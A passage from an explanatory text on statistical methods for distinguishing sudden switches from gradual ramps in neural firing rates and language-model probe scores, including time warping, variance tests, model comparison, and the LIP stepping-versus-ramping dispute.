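The jump also lasts, because a random walk keeps every change it makes. The other 49 changes average about −0.05 standard deviations each, so the mean drifts down slightly on either side of the jump. That drift is a clue, but it disappears if the researcher looks for the largest change in either direction and flips the sign of the falls. The average jump is then about 2.5 standard deviations. With independent noise around a fixed level, the largest rise runs from an unusually low value to an unusually high one, and the mean returns to that level immediately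 afterward.

More data doesn't solve the problem. Sliding a step along each trace until it fits best is the same kind of procedure as the one analysed in *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024). There, a researcher slides each recording of pure noise to the position where it best matches a template, then averages the recordings, and the average comes to resemble the template. Balanov and colleagues proved, for one-dimensional signals in normally distributed noise, that the features that determine where the edges fall converge on those of the template. The squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recordings, so a larger data set makes the false image more convincing. The mistake is named after a demonstration with a portrait of Einstein, and it was central to a public dispute over a structure of an HIV molecule published in 2013.

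More elaborate methods carry a similar risk. A *hidden Markov model* treats a recording as a sequence of a few distinct states and estimates when the recording switches from one to the next. *Perturbation of amygdala-cortical projections reduces ensemble coherence of palatability coding* applies one to neurons in the taste area of the cortex, where averages aligned on taste delivery show ramps, and realigns each trial on the moment when the probability of a chosen state reaches 0.5. But the model describes any recording as a sequence of states, so it can divide a gradual ramp into states too.

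### Checking that the switch is real

One safeguard is to split the data from each response, find the switch in one half, and average the other half across responses, lined up on the switch. The split has to be within each response because different responses may switch at different times. For a language model, a researcher could generate 40 continuations from each sentence of a response, use 20 to locate the largest rise in the share that reach a given answer, and average the shares from the other 20. Williams and colleagues do something similar with neurons recorded together. They estimate the timing of each trial from all the neurons except one, then use that estimate to align the neuron they left out.

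This removes jumps that come from measurement error, because the errors in one half don't recur in the other. It doesn't help if the signal itself wanders. In the random walk above, two perfectly accurate measurements would show the largest rise at the same point, so the second would show the same jump of 2.25 standard deviations.

A researcher can account for wandering by running the whole procedure on simulated ramps. Suppose a score gains an average of 0.02 per sentence over 40 sentences, like the true ramp in the earlier example, but each change varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.02. When such ramps are lined up on their largest rises, they show an average jump of about 0.06. A jump of 0.06 in real responses would therefore not be evidence of switching, while a jump of 0.5 would be hard to explain with these ramps. If the simulated ramps are smoother than the real signal,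 however, almost any response will look like a switch.

*Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* describes a common alternative, which is to run the hidden Markov analysis on shuffled data and check that the result disappears. This is a weaker test for telling switches from ramps, because shuffling the order of the moments destroys both, so a ramp could pass as easily as a switch.

Anything that falls steadily during a response will be lower on average after any dividing line than before it. In the maze experiment, for example, the model's uncertainty about the state of the maze, measured from its answers to direct questions, averaged 0.392 bits before commitment and 0.336 bits afterwards. A steady decline could produce that difference even if nothing special happened at commitment. Position-matched controls address this problem by comparing the sentences at the inferred switch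 with others at similar positions.

Okcu and colleagues did this with the model's activations, which they averaged over each sentence. They then sorted the sentences into 12 clusters without using information about the decision. One cluster accounted for 14.0% of the sentences at commitment, but only 5.9% of position-matched sentences from the same decisions. The activations therefore change around commitment by more than position explains.

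Part of this difference probably reflects changes of preference in general, because the preferred move usually changes at the commitment point, while fewer than 5% of all sentences contain a change. Okcu and colleagues also compared every change of preference with events shuffled to other places in the same decision, and the same cluster was 1.64 times as common at the real changes. The result also doesn't establish that the activations jump. Each sentence is assigned to a single cluster, so even a slow drift will look sudden when it crosses a boundary between clusters.

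They also ran a placebo test on the written reasoning, replacing the real commitment position with one taken from a response of similar length. The share of sentences describing the maze fell from 68% before commitment to 29% afterwards, and the share working on the solution rose from 25% to 45%. Both changes were larger than those at the placebo positions. The share stating a conclusion rose from 1% to 12%, but this was no more than they would expect from ordinary progress through the response.

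### Time warping

Aligning trials on one event leaves a second event misaligned when the gap between the two events varies from trial to trial. *Time warping* corrects for this by stretching and compressing each trial's time axis until the trials match a common template.

In the version by Williams and colleagues, each neuron has one template, its typical activity over time, and each trial has a warping function that converts clock time into template time. The simplest function only shifts the template earlier or later. A linear one can also stretch or compress the whole template, and a piecewise linear one can stretch some parts more than others. A program adjusts the templates and warping functions together to minimise the squared difference between predicted and recorded activity.

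They applied this to neural activity from a monkey that saw a target, waited for a variable delay and then reached for it. Shifting the trials lined up the activity around the movement but blurred the response to the target, while a linear warp lined up both.

The method assumes that every trial contains the same pattern in the same order, and that all the neurons speed up and slow down together. No single template fits a neuron that switches up on some trials and down on others. Flexible warps can also fit noise. When Williams and colleagues simulated 100 trials that differed only by a shift, a fully nonlinear method produced a noisy template and needlessly complicated warps. Krotov and colleagues warn that warping may amplify noise by lining it up. To choose between simple and flexible warps, Williams and colleagues fit the warping functions on some of the neurons and the templates on some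 of the trials, then test the predictions on neurons and trials left out of both fits.

Flexible warping has a more basic drawback for telling switches from ramps, because it preserves the levels of a trace but changes its slopes. Suppose one response's score climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 over 30 sentences and another's makes the same climb within two. An unrestricted warp can make the two curves identical by squeezing the first climb and stretching the second. The difference in speed then shows up only in the warping functions, not in the average of the warped traces. A warp that only shifts the traces doesn't change how long each transition takes.

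Language-model responses also fit a common template poorly. Some traces are high from the start, as on the "New World Order" question, and stretching a flat trace cannot make it rise.

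## Telling switches from ramps by more than the mean

However the traces are aligned, their mean gives one number per moment and discards how far each trace lies from it. This spread helps tell switches from ramps, because traces that switch at different times lie far from their mean for much of the recording, while identical ramps all match it.

### Spread between traces

If a share p of the traces has switched, and each switch has height h, then

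variance across traces = p(1 − p)h²

In the earlier example of ten responses, h is 0.8. At sentence 4, when one response has switched, the standard deviation across responses is 0.24. It peaks at 0.4 at sentence 20, when five responses are at each level, and returns to zero at sentence 40. Ten identical ramps have almost the same mean, but their standard deviation is zero throughout.

The variance can also be written as (m − a)(b − m), where a is the low level, b is the high level and m is the mean. This is the largest variance that traces confined between a and b can have with that mean. So if the standard deviation at sentence 20 were 0.2 rather than 0.4, some responses would have to lie between the two levels.

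A large spread is weaker evidence for switching, because ramps can also differ from one another. If their slopes vary with a standard deviation of 0.01 per sentence, the traces have a standard deviation of 0.2 at sentence 20 and 0.4 at sentence 40. Random walks also spread out. If the change at each sentence has a standard deviation of 0.05, the walks have a standard deviation of about 0.22 after 20 sentences and 0.32 after 40. A later fall in the spread isn't unique to switches either, since walks that stop at a common bound also end up close together.

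The shape of the distribution is more informative. Switching traces form two clusters, near 0.1 and 0.9, which stay in place while traces move from one to the other. Ramps with varying slopes usually form one cluster that rises and widens. They can form two clusters, for example if half the questions are easy and half are hard, but then the clusters move, so it helps to look at the distribution at several points in time.

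Noise can merge the clusters. Two equally large, normally distributed clusters show separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. A probe score that jumps by 0.8 therefore shows two peaks if the noise has a standard deviation below 0.4. But when a neuron jumps from 30 to 60 spikes per second, the two clusters of spike counts in a 50-millisecond window are too close together, and their combined distribution has a single peak.

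Switches are easier to detect when the two firing rates are further apart. Mohl and colleagues (2020) tested a method for deciding whether a neuron fires at one of two known rates on each trial or at some intermediate rate on all of them. With rates of 50 and 20 spikes per second and more than 20 simulated trials, it identified both cases correctly over 97% of the time. But a trial that switches in the middle of the counting window also produces an intermediate count, so a window long enough to reduce the noise can hide the switch.

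### Separating the firing rate from spike noise

For neurons, most of the spread in the counts comes from the randomness of the spikes. Churchland, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Variance as a Signature of Neural Computations during Decision Making*, split the variance of a spike count into two parts:

variance of the count = variance of the expected count + average spike noise

Suppose a neuron fires at 30 spikes per second on half the trials and at 60 on the other half. The expected counts in a 50-millisecond window are then 1.5 and 3, which have a variance of 0.56. Poisson noise adds a variance equal to the mean count, 2.25, so only a fifth of the total variance helps distinguish switches from ramps.

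Churchland and colleagues isolated it by subtracting an estimate of the spike noise, which they assumed was the mean count times a constant φ specific to each neuron. For Poisson spikes φ is 1, but nobody knows its value in real neurons. Because the remainder can't be negative, φ can't exceed the smallest ratio of variance to mean that the neuron showed in any window. They used this upper limit as φ, and its median across their neurons was 0.46.

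A wrong φ can greatly distort the estimate. If the true value in the example were 0.8 and a researcher assumed 1, the estimated variance of the expected count would fall from 0.56 to 0.11. Churchland and colleagues therefore put more weight on changes in this variance over time than on its absolute value.

They applied the method to 70 LIP neurons in the moving-dots task, using 60-millisecond windows. From about 170 milliseconds after the dots began to move, the variance of the expected count rose linearly, as it would for a random walk. Just before an eye movement into the response field, it fell steeply, which suggests the rates were converging on a common level. φ could account for the linear rise only if it changed over time in just the right way. The rise remained when they kept only trials with reaction times above 700 milliseconds, so it didn't come from short trials dropping out.

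### Correlation between moments

Variance at separate moments doesn't show whether the trials with high expected spike counts at one moment still have high ones later. Churchland and colleagues added a second measure, the correlation across trials between the expected counts in two time windows. Spike noise should be independent between windows, so only the two variances need correcting for it, not the covariance.

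A random walk's position at a later time t₂ is its position at an earlier time t₁ plus further random changes. With both times counted from the start of the walk, the correlation between the two positions across trials is √(t₁/t₂), which is 0.5 for 100 and 400 milliseconds. If each trial is a straight ramp with its own slope, the correlation is 1, because a trial that is ahead early stays ahead. If the rate at each moment is a new random value multiplied by a growing factor, the correlation is 0. The LIP data followed the random-walk pattern, which is good evidence against the other two accounts.

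Variance and correlation that match a random walk are weak evidence against switches, because switches can produce the same match. Suppose each trace starts at zero and jumps either up or down by h, with equal probability, and the switch times are spread evenly over the trial. If p is the share of traces that have switched by a given time, the variance at that time is ph², and the correlation between two times is √(p₁/p₂), where p₁ is the share at the earlier time. Since p grows in proportion to time, the variance grows linearly and the correlation equals √(t₁/t₂), exactly as in a random walk. *No cause for pause* (Latimer, Huk and Pillow, 2017) found that the correlation measure didn't reliably distinguish ramping from stepping in recordings from real neurons.

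| Type of trace | Variance across traces | Correlation between two moments | Distribution of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ramps with varying slopes | grows with the square of time | 1 | one cluster that rises and widens |
| Random walk with drift, no bound | grows in proportion to time | √(t₁/t₂) | one cluster that rises and widens |
| Switches, all upward | p(1 − p)h², rises then falls | positive, weaker for distant moments | two clusters at fixed levels |
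| Switches, half up and half down | ph² | √(p₁/p₂) | three clusters at fixed levels |

Churchland and colleagues also tested switching more directly, using 0% coherence trials that ended in an eye movement into the response field. They assumed that any switches in these trials went upward. Spike counts from the start of the decision represented the low state, and counts from just before the eye movement represented the high state. They mixed the two in whatever proportion reproduced the observed mean at each moment. After the first window, the mixture had a larger variance than the real data in all 600 repetitions.

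The test uses the limit (m − a)(b − m), so it depends on choosing the right high level, b. Suppose the low rate is 20 spikes per second, the current mean is 30, and the rate just before the eye movement is 60. A mixture of the low and high rates should then have a variance of 10 × 30 = 300. But if the decision takes the neuron only to 45, and the rest of the rise belongs to the movement, the variance should be 10 × 15 = 150. The test rejects only a mixture of the two chosen rates, so it could miss a neuron that switches to a lower level before a final burst. Latimer (2015), in a doctoral dissertation, argues more generally that the mean and variance are often poor at separating continuous from discrete changes.

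### One large change or many small ones

Switches and ramps differ in how a single trace changes, so it makes sense to examine those changes directly. But the variance of the changes distinguishes the two no better than the variance of the levels does. In a random walk, the variance of the change over k sentences grows in proportion to k. It also does so when switches happen at scattered times, because a longer stretch is more likely to contain the switch.

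Switches and ramps also differ in how the changes within a trace are distributed. In a switching trace, most changes are close to zero and one is very large. A common measure of this is *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the changes divided by the square of their average square. It is 3 for normally distributed changes with mean zero, and 40 for a trace with one jump and 39 changes of exactly zero.

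Measurement noise makes switches harder to tell from ramps. If every score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between neighbouring scores has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The largest of 40 such errors will typically be around 0.3, so a jump of 0.8 stands out but one of 0.2 doesn't. A single bad score can also produce a large rise followed immediately by a large fall, so a rise counts as a switch only if the scores stay high afterwards.

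Spike counts are noisier still. A neuron that jumps from 30 to 60 spikes per second halfway through a one-second trial fires, on average, 15 more spikes in the second half than in the first. A neuron that climbs steadily from 30 to 60 fires 7.5 more. In both cases, random variation gives that difference a standard deviation of 6.7 spikes. From a single trial, we might be able to tell that the rate rose, but we could say very little about whether it jumped or climbed.

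Brandenberger, Mossel and Sridhar (2025), in *Detecting abrupt changes in point processes*, proved a general limit on detecting brief jumps in an event rate. When the baseline rate is smooth but otherwise unknown, a method can find a jump that is much larger than the square root of that rate. If the jump is much smaller, in some cases no method can find it. The theorem concerns very high event rates, so it doesn't give a threshold for a single neuron. A lasting switch is easier to detect than a brief one because more spikes provide evidence of it, but a ramp also has time to rise over the longer period.

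### Adding up the hidden trajectories

The remaining option is to pool evidence from all the trials without averaging them first. A researcher writes a complete model of how each kind of neuron would produce its spikes, then checks which model makes the recorded spikes more probable. The firing rate is a *latent variable*, meaning it affects the data but is not observed.

Latimer and colleagues compared two such accounts. In their *stepping model*, the rate starts at one level and jumps once to a higher or a lower one. The direction and timing of the jump are random, with probabilities that depend on the coherence. In their *ramping model*, a hidden quantity x changes in every 10-millisecond interval:

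new x = old x + β + ωε

Here β is a steady drift that depends on the coherence, ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and ω sets the amount of noise. The firing rate is proportional to x, except that negative values give a rate close to zero. When x reaches an upper bound, the rate stays constant from then on. Spikes are Poisson in both models.

Many hidden trajectories could have produced the same spikes, so the calculation has to include all of them. In an example trial, three 100-millisecond windows contain 2, 3 and 7 spikes. We assume that the low state produces an average of 3 spikes per window and the high state 6, and that the neuron is equally likely to switch before the first, second or third window, or not at all.

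| Trajectory | Expected counts | Probability of 2, 3 and 7 spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Switch before window 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 0.0005 |
| Switch before window 2 | 3, 6, 6 | 0.0028 |
| Switch before window 3 | 3, 3, 6 | 0.0069 |
| No switch | 3, 3, 3 | 0.0011 |
| Average over the four | | 0.0028 |
| Steady ramp | 3, 4.5, 6 | 0.0052 |

The trajectory with a late jump fits the counts best, but the stepping model also allows three others, so the probability it gives the counts is the average over all four, 0.0028. The ramp makes the same counts almost twice as probable. It would do worse on other trials, such as one where the count is already high in the first window, so choosing between the models requires the product of the probabilities over many trials. The table also shows how to infer a switch time. Under the stepping model, the late switch accounts for 61% of the total probability.

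In the ramping model, x can take infinitely many paths, so Latimer and colleagues used *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which draws paths and parameter values at random, in proportion to their probability given the spikes.

A flexible model can fit noise, so comparing the best fits isn't enough. Three common measures account for this. *Held-out likelihood* is the probability a model gives to trials left out of the fitting. A *Bayes factor* is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the data, each averaged over all the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. The *deviance information criterion* (DIC) is the deviance (−2 times the log-likelihood) averaged over the parameter values that remain plausible after fitting, plus a penalty for the effective number of parameters. Researchers prefer the model with the lower DIC and usually treat a difference of more than 10 as strong support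 for it. In Latimer's dissertation, held-out likelihood gave results consistent with the other two measures but took far more computing because every model had to be fitted ten times.

The comparison also depends on the assumed distribution of switch times. An ordinary hidden Markov model has a constant hazard, so it predicts many early switches. If real switches tend to come later, it could fit the data worse than a ramping model for that reason alone. The stepping model avoids this by using a more flexible distribution, which can resemble the distribution of times at which a random walk reaches its bound.

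### Traces that fit neither model

A comparison between two models can favor one even if both are wrong, and real traces may lie somewhere between a single jump and a steady climb. Suppose a trace rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in n equal jumps whose times are independent of one another. The variance across traces is then p(1 − p)h²/n, where p is the probability that any given jump has happened and h is the total rise, 0.8. Halfway up, the standard deviation is 0.4 with one jump, 0.2 with four and 0.1 with sixteen, so it falls gradually, with no natural point at which a few small switches become a ramp.

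A random walk can resemble a switch if its noise is large enough to carry it all the way to the bound in a few intervals. Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) fitted a more flexible ramping model in *Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking responses of LIP neurons*. They found such high noise in many neurons and suggested that stepping and ramping may therefore be less distinct than their names imply.

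In language models, whether a change looks like a switch or a ramp can depend on the scale. A probe usually turns a score into a probability through an S-shaped function. If the score, measured in log odds, climbs steadily from −4 to 4 over 40 sentences, the probability takes about 22 sentences to go from 10% to 90%. If the score climbs steadily from −20 to 20 over the same 40 sentences, the probability takes between four and five. The second change looks like a switch in probability but is a steady ramp in log odds, so researchers who report that a model "switches" need to specify what they measured.

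### Tests on simulated neurons

One way to check a comparison of step and ramp models is to run it on simulated neurons whose true behaviour is known. Latimer reports that the method reliably identified which of the two models had produced the simulated data. *Movement controls bias decision-signal estimates across the brain* reports lower accuracy for small samples. With Poisson spikes, 40 trials and a rate of 20 spikes per second, its comparison was right 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Reaching 80% took about 160 trials, or about 320 with more realistic spike noise. The median recording session it examined had about 53 trials.

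As the random-walk noise increased, the comparison still classified true steps correctly but misclassified more of the true ramps. More trials don't necessarily remove this kind of bias. Poublan-Couzardot, Lecaignard and colleagues (2023) found in their own simulations that small samples made model selection random, whereas a weak signal made it consistent but biased.

All of these tests assume that the simulated neurons resemble real ones. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, showed how much the results depend on this assumption. They simulated neurons from the ramping model of Latimer and colleagues and ran the original comparison, which correctly favoured ramping in 31 of 32 data sets. Then they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the simulated rates. The gradual change stayed the same, but the comparison now strongly favoured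 stepping.

The reason is that the ramping model had an upper bound but no lower one. When x drifted downward, it could keep falling, so the model predicted almost no spikes late in the trial. Suppose the true rate settles at 10 spikes per second while the fitted rate has sunk to 0.1. Half a second contains about five spikes, each 100 times as probable at the higher rate. After allowing for the silent moments, which favour the lower rate, this single trial puts the ramping model about 18 units of log likelihood behind, or 36 on the DIC scale. The stepping model avoids this penalty because its lower level can be 10. The original simulations couldn't reveal the problem because neurons simulated from the ramping model don't produce those late spikes.

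Chandrasekaran, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2018), in *Brittleness in model selection analysis of single neuron firing rates*, found that the weakness is more general. They simulated data that matched one theory in concept but departed from its exact mathematical form, and the comparison often ranked the other theory's model higher. The departures that could cause this were a small mismatch in the assumed probability distributions, a secondary signal mixed in with the decision signal, and parameters that changed over time. They also found features in recordings from monkey cortex that suggest real comparisons could be affected.

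Small mismatches matter because the evidence adds up over trials. With 500 trials, an error that has nothing to do with switching or ramping but makes each trial 1% less probable under one model lowers that model's log likelihood by about 5, enough for a DIC difference of 10. The assumption of Poisson spikes could be one source of such errors. Churchland and colleagues' estimates of φ were mostly well below 1, so their neurons probably fired more regularly than a Poisson process would.

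A partial safeguard is to simulate data from the winning model and compare them with the recordings on features that the fit didn't target, such as the variance over time. Latimer and colleagues did this for both their stepping and ramping models. A poor match shows that the model is missing something, but not what. The ramping model has no lower bound, which distorts the variance as well as the likelihood, so both measures can favour stepping because of the same flaw.

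## The dispute over single neurons in the monkey parietal cortex

Neuroscientists learned about many of these pitfalls by arguing over 40 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Between 2015 and 2019, they compared stepping and ramping models several times, changing some of the assumptions each time, and the share of neurons that seemed to switch fell from about three-quarters to about half.

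### The case for switching

Latimer and colleagues used recordings from the fixed-duration version of the moving-dots task. The dots moved for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, and the monkey then had to wait another 500 milliseconds before looking at a target. The analysis ran from 200 milliseconds after the dots began to move until 200 milliseconds after they stopped, which excluded activity accompanying the eye movement. All 40 neurons fired very differently for the two choices, and their average firing rates ramped, typically upward when the monkey chose the target in the response field and downward when it chose the other one.

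Both models were fitted to a neuron's spikes using the direction and coherence of the dots, but not the monkey's choice. The stepping model was more flexible. For each coherence, it had two parameters, which set when the switch tended to come and how often it was upward, while the ramping model had only a drift. But DIC, the measure used to compare the models, penalizes this extra flexibility.

DIC favoured the stepping model for 31 of the 40 neurons. A DIC difference greater than 10 usually counts as strong support, and by that standard the support was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in six. The evidence was weak for the other nine. Bayes factors also favoured stepping overall.

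Latimer and colleagues then simulated spikes from the fitted models and used R² to measure how well they matched the recordings. R² is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a match no better than a flat line at the mean, and negative for a worse one. For the averaged firing rates, R² was 0.94 for stepping and 0.78 for ramping, so both models did acceptably. For the variance across trials, it was 0.40 for stepping and −0.49 for ramping. The stepping model did much better on trials with strong motion away from the response field, where the variance in the recordings fell over time. But 0.40 isn't a close match, and its 95% credible interval extended down to 0.09.

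The inferred switches were also related to the monkey's choices. *Choice probability* is the chance that a neuron fires more on a random trial that ends in one choice than on a random trial that ends in the other. It is 0.5 if the firing is unrelated to the choice. Choice probability grew roughly in a straight line when Latimer and colleagues aligned the trials on the dots, but rose abruptly when they aligned them on the inferred switches. The model's estimate of whether a neuron had switched to a higher firing rate by 700 milliseconds also predicted the choice better, on average, than a count of its spikes. Since the model was fitted without using the choices, this is good evidence that the inferred states are related to the decision. It is weaker evidence that the switches are sudden, because a fast climb at a variable time would give much the same result.

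The realigned firing rates look like even stronger evidence for sudden switches. The rate was nearly constant on either side of the inferred switch. The average rate after the switch varied with motion coherence because stronger motion changed how many of the switches went up. After upward switches, the rate was about the same at every coherence, and the same was true after downward switches. But Latimer and colleagues accepted that realignment alone can't rule out ramping, and based their case on the model comparison.

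They also allowed that the monkey might still accumulate evidence for its decision in another part of the brain, with LIP neurons reflecting only the outcome. Or many LIP neurons might switch at different times within one trial, so that their combined activity ramps even though no single neuron's does.

### When accumulation starts

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, objected that the comparison was unfair to ramping. The ten signatories included several of the researchers who had built the case for accumulation in LIP. They accepted that LIP neurons can switch, as happens when a monkey quickly plans an eye movement to a visible target. But they argued that testing for accumulation requires knowing when the monkey is accumulating, and that this was hard to work out from these data.

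A monkey that used all the dots it saw should be more accurate when it sees them for longer. When independent pieces of evidence are added up, the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of time, so a monkey that is right 75% of the time after 500 milliseconds should be right about 83% of the time after 1,000. In the recorded sessions, accuracy was flat over that range, so the monkey had probably decided well before the dots stopped.

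How long the monkey took to decide is uncertain. Shadlen and colleagues estimated a median of about 250 milliseconds from a later experiment with the same monkey, which covered a wider range of durations. But the monkey had been markedly less accurate during the sessions that Latimer and colleagues analysed. The figure would be about 310 milliseconds if the monkey was less sensitive to the motion and sometimes guessed, but also demanded more evidence. It could be as low as 70 milliseconds if the monkey simply stopped early. The monkey might also have waited for a conspicuous moment in the motion and based its answer on that, without accumulating evidence at all.

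On any of these interpretations, the decision took up only part of the trial and did not necessarily begin at the same time on every trial. The stepping model allowed the switch to happen at any time, whereas the ramping model required the drift to begin at a fixed time.

A single jump can fit a gradual climb better than a straight ramp does if the ramp has to begin at the start of the trial. Suppose that a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second for the first 300 milliseconds of a 700-millisecond trial, then its rate climbs steadily to 40 over the next 250 milliseconds and stays there. A jump from 20 to 40 halfway through the climb has a typical error of 3.5 spikes per second over the whole trial. A straight ramp that has to start rising from 20 as soon as the trial begins has a typical error of 4.2, even with the best possible slope. The real ramping model also has noise, which lets its path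 bend, but a path that stays flat for 300 milliseconds and then climbs is unlikely under a steady drift.

Shadlen and colleagues argued that short ramps starting at random times could explain most of the other findings, including the wide spread of the inferred switch times, the pattern of the variance, and how well the inferred states predicted choices. They also noted that the inferred switch times didn't depend on the strength of the motion. Accumulation that begins when the dots appear should reach its bound sooner when the motion is strong, but variation in the start time could hide this effect.

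Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*. They wrote that the critics were discussing extrapolations that Latimer and colleagues had never made. They considered the relation between neural activity and behaviour, and possible extensions of the standard models, "not germane" to the finding that stepping described most of these spike trains better than the usual ramping model.

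This is a fair defence of the statistical result. But the original title says that the spike trains "reveal discrete steps", which is a claim about the neurons. That claim is much weaker if a ramp with a variable start would have fitted the data just as well.

### Reaction times

Shadlen and colleagues point out that in the reaction-time task, LIP averages aligned on the eye movement begin to climb long before the end of trials with long reaction times. If LIP neurons only reflected a decision made elsewhere, they should switch together once the decision was over. The monkey moves its eyes as soon as it has decided, so the averages should then stay neutral for most of the trial and jump near the end.

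This is strong evidence against switches that all come at the end of the decision, but not against switches scattered throughout it, which would also make the average climb. Shadlen and colleagues accept this and rely on a different experiment to rule out scattered switches.

Latimer and colleagues had also compared the models on older reaction-time recordings. They analysed 16 of the 54 neurons in that data set, and the stepping model did better for 12 of the 16. They called this an initial comparison and said it would need more data and models that could handle the overlap between the decision and the eye movement.

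The critics thought this result showed very little. By their count, only ten of the 16 neurons had average responses whose ramping depended on both coherence and choice, and the ramping model fit four of those ten better. The average DIC difference was about 19 in favour of stepping, but it fell to 10 when one outlying neuron was excluded. About 12% of the trials involved less than 150 milliseconds of accumulation, and a climb that short is easy to mistake for a switch. The model also assumed the same starting time for all the neurons, although the published data showed that it varied considerably.

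### Responses to a series of shapes

To rule out scattered switches, Shadlen and colleagues turned to experiments in which monkeys saw a series of shapes instead of moving dots. Each shape was a separate piece of evidence for one of the targets, and some shapes gave stronger evidence than others. The firing of LIP neurons rose or fell after each shape by an amount that depended on how strongly that shape favoured the target.

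An average over neurons that each switch once could also look graded, because stronger evidence might make more of them switch. But Shadlen and colleagues argued that each shape's effect on the average should then shrink over the series, since fewer neurons are left to switch. If a fifth of the remaining neurons switch at each shape, the fourth shape should move the average only about half as much as the first. In the recordings, the effect did not shrink.

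This argument depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that a neuron that has not yet switched will switch at a given shape. If that chance rises from 1/4 at the first shape to 1/3 at the second, 1/2 at the third and 1 at the fourth, the same number of neurons switch at each shape, and the average effect stays constant. A stepping model with a rising hazard rate could therefore pass this test.

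Single trials are harder to explain by switching. Shadlen and colleagues show a trial on which the firing rate changes several times during the series, in line with the accumulated evidence. A neuron that switches once and stays at its new level can't do this. But an estimate of the firing rate on one trial is noisy, and one example can't show how common the pattern is, so their argument depends largely on the analyses of whole populations that they cite.

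Latimer and colleagues answered that average firing rates in other tasks had no bearing on their findings. A neuron might well behave differently when evidence arrives in separate pieces, and the monkeys trained on shapes were doing a different task from those watching dots. The shape experiments do make it hard to believe that LIP neurons in general can fire at only three levels, but they are weaker evidence about what the 40 neurons did during the dots task.

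### A floor under the firing rate

The Comment also briefly mentioned that the ramping model handled falling rates badly. Zylberberg and Shadlen thought the reply had not addressed this, and wrote a second paper about it later in 2016. That paper includes the simulations described earlier, in which an extra 10 spikes per second made ramping neurons look like stepping ones.

Latimer and colleagues had left out a lower bound because, in the usual theory of LIP, two groups of neurons race to an upper bound and the losing group has no lower bound to hit. Zylberberg and Shadlen replied that the losing group's firing rate should still stop changing when the winning group reaches its bound, wherever it is at that point. This fits the averages, in which the rate falls quickly after strong motion away from the response field and then levels off at around 10 spikes per second. The original ramping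 model can hold a rate steady only at its upper bound or close to zero.

So on these trials the model could avoid predicting near-silence only by artificial means, such as making the downward drift shallower than it was early in the trial or letting some trials wander upward. When Zylberberg and Shadlen simulated the model with the published settings, more than 20% of trials with strong motion away from the response field ended at the upper bound, where the neuron fires as if the monkey had chosen the target in the response field.

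Such a mixture can match the average, but it raises the variance. Suppose the upper bound is 50 spikes per second. If 20% of trials are at the bound and 80% are silent, the mean rate is 10, as in the recordings. In a 25-millisecond window, the spike count of a neuron firing steadily at 10 spikes per second has a variance of 0.25, while that of the mixture has a variance of 0.50. This would explain why the variance rose in the ramping simulations but fell in the recordings. The R² of −0.49 is therefore mainly evidence against a ramping model without a floor, and only weak evidence against ramping in general.

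Zylberberg and Shadlen tested this diagnosis on the published fits. If late spikes caused the bias, neurons whose low state was nearly silent should show less of it, because they fire few late spikes. The ramping model did better for five of the nine neurons with a fitted low rate below 2 spikes per second, but for only four of the other 31. If the low rate were unrelated to which model did better, this many of the neurons better fit by ramping would fall in the nearly silent group less than 2% of the time. The result fits the diagnosis, although the nearly silent neurons could differ from the rest in some other way.

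They then went back to the 16 neurons from the reaction-time task. For each neuron, they deleted spikes at random from every 50-millisecond stretch, at about the low rate from the stepping fit. This lowered the firing rate but kept its time course. When they reran the original comparison, the favoured model changed for six neurons. In the table, a positive number favours stepping and a negative one favours ramping.

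| Neuron | DIC difference, original spikes | DIC difference, after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| n625 | 13.0 | −46.0 |
| b107 | 6.1 | −2.7 |
| b108 | 21.3 | −155.6 |
| b117 | 26.1 | −10.6 |
| b125 | 78.0 | −1.1 |
| n618 | −71.7 | 35.4 |

After the deletion, the number of neurons that favoured ramping doubled from four to eight. Before the deletion, 11 neurons favoured stepping and three favoured ramping by a difference greater than 10. Afterward, five neurons favoured each model by that margin.

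The method is crude. Deletion can't remove spikes from a stretch that has none, so a neuron with a low rate of 10 spikes per second would still fire at about 6.7 afterwards. Random deletion also makes the spike counts more irregular than a Poisson process, which might itself affect the comparison. And late spikes don't explain why neuron n618 went from strong support for ramping to strong support for stepping. The table does show that a DIC difference of 20 or even 70, far above the conventional threshold, can disappear after a change that doesn't alter the time course of the firing.

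Zylberberg and Shadlen didn't fit a corrected ramping model to the recordings. They noted that this would require assuming what stops a falling firing rate, and the most likely cause, another group of neurons reaching its bound, can't be seen in a recording of one neuron.

### The rebuttal

In 2017, Latimer and colleagues ran the missing comparison and several others. First they fitted their models to only an early period of each trial, when the ramping model has had less time to sink toward zero. The stepping model still did better, so late spikes can't fully explain its advantage. But they may contribute to it even in this early period, because easy decisions take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to Zylberberg and Shadlen, so a period long enough to cover the hard decisions also includes firing from after the easy ones.

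Latimer and colleagues then added a baseline to the ramping model, as their critics had proposed. The baseline is a minimum firing rate that the neuron keeps even when the model's hidden quantity goes negative. With this change, each model described about half of the neurons better than the other model did. Zylberberg and Shadlen had predicted roughly this split from their indirect evidence, and Latimer and colleagues called it "a pleasing moment of agreement".

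They still disagreed about what the result meant. Latimer and colleagues found that many of the neurons whose classification had changed didn't strictly show the classic ramp in their averages. Such neurons reveal little about whether averaging creates the ramp, because their averages have no ramp to explain. This is a reasonable point, but it is in tension with the first paper, which had selected its 40 neurons partly because their averages ramped. Shadlen and colleagues had made a similar objection about the reaction-time neurons, but in support of the opposite conclusion. The proportion of neurons that seem to switch depends on which neurons researchers include as well as on the models.

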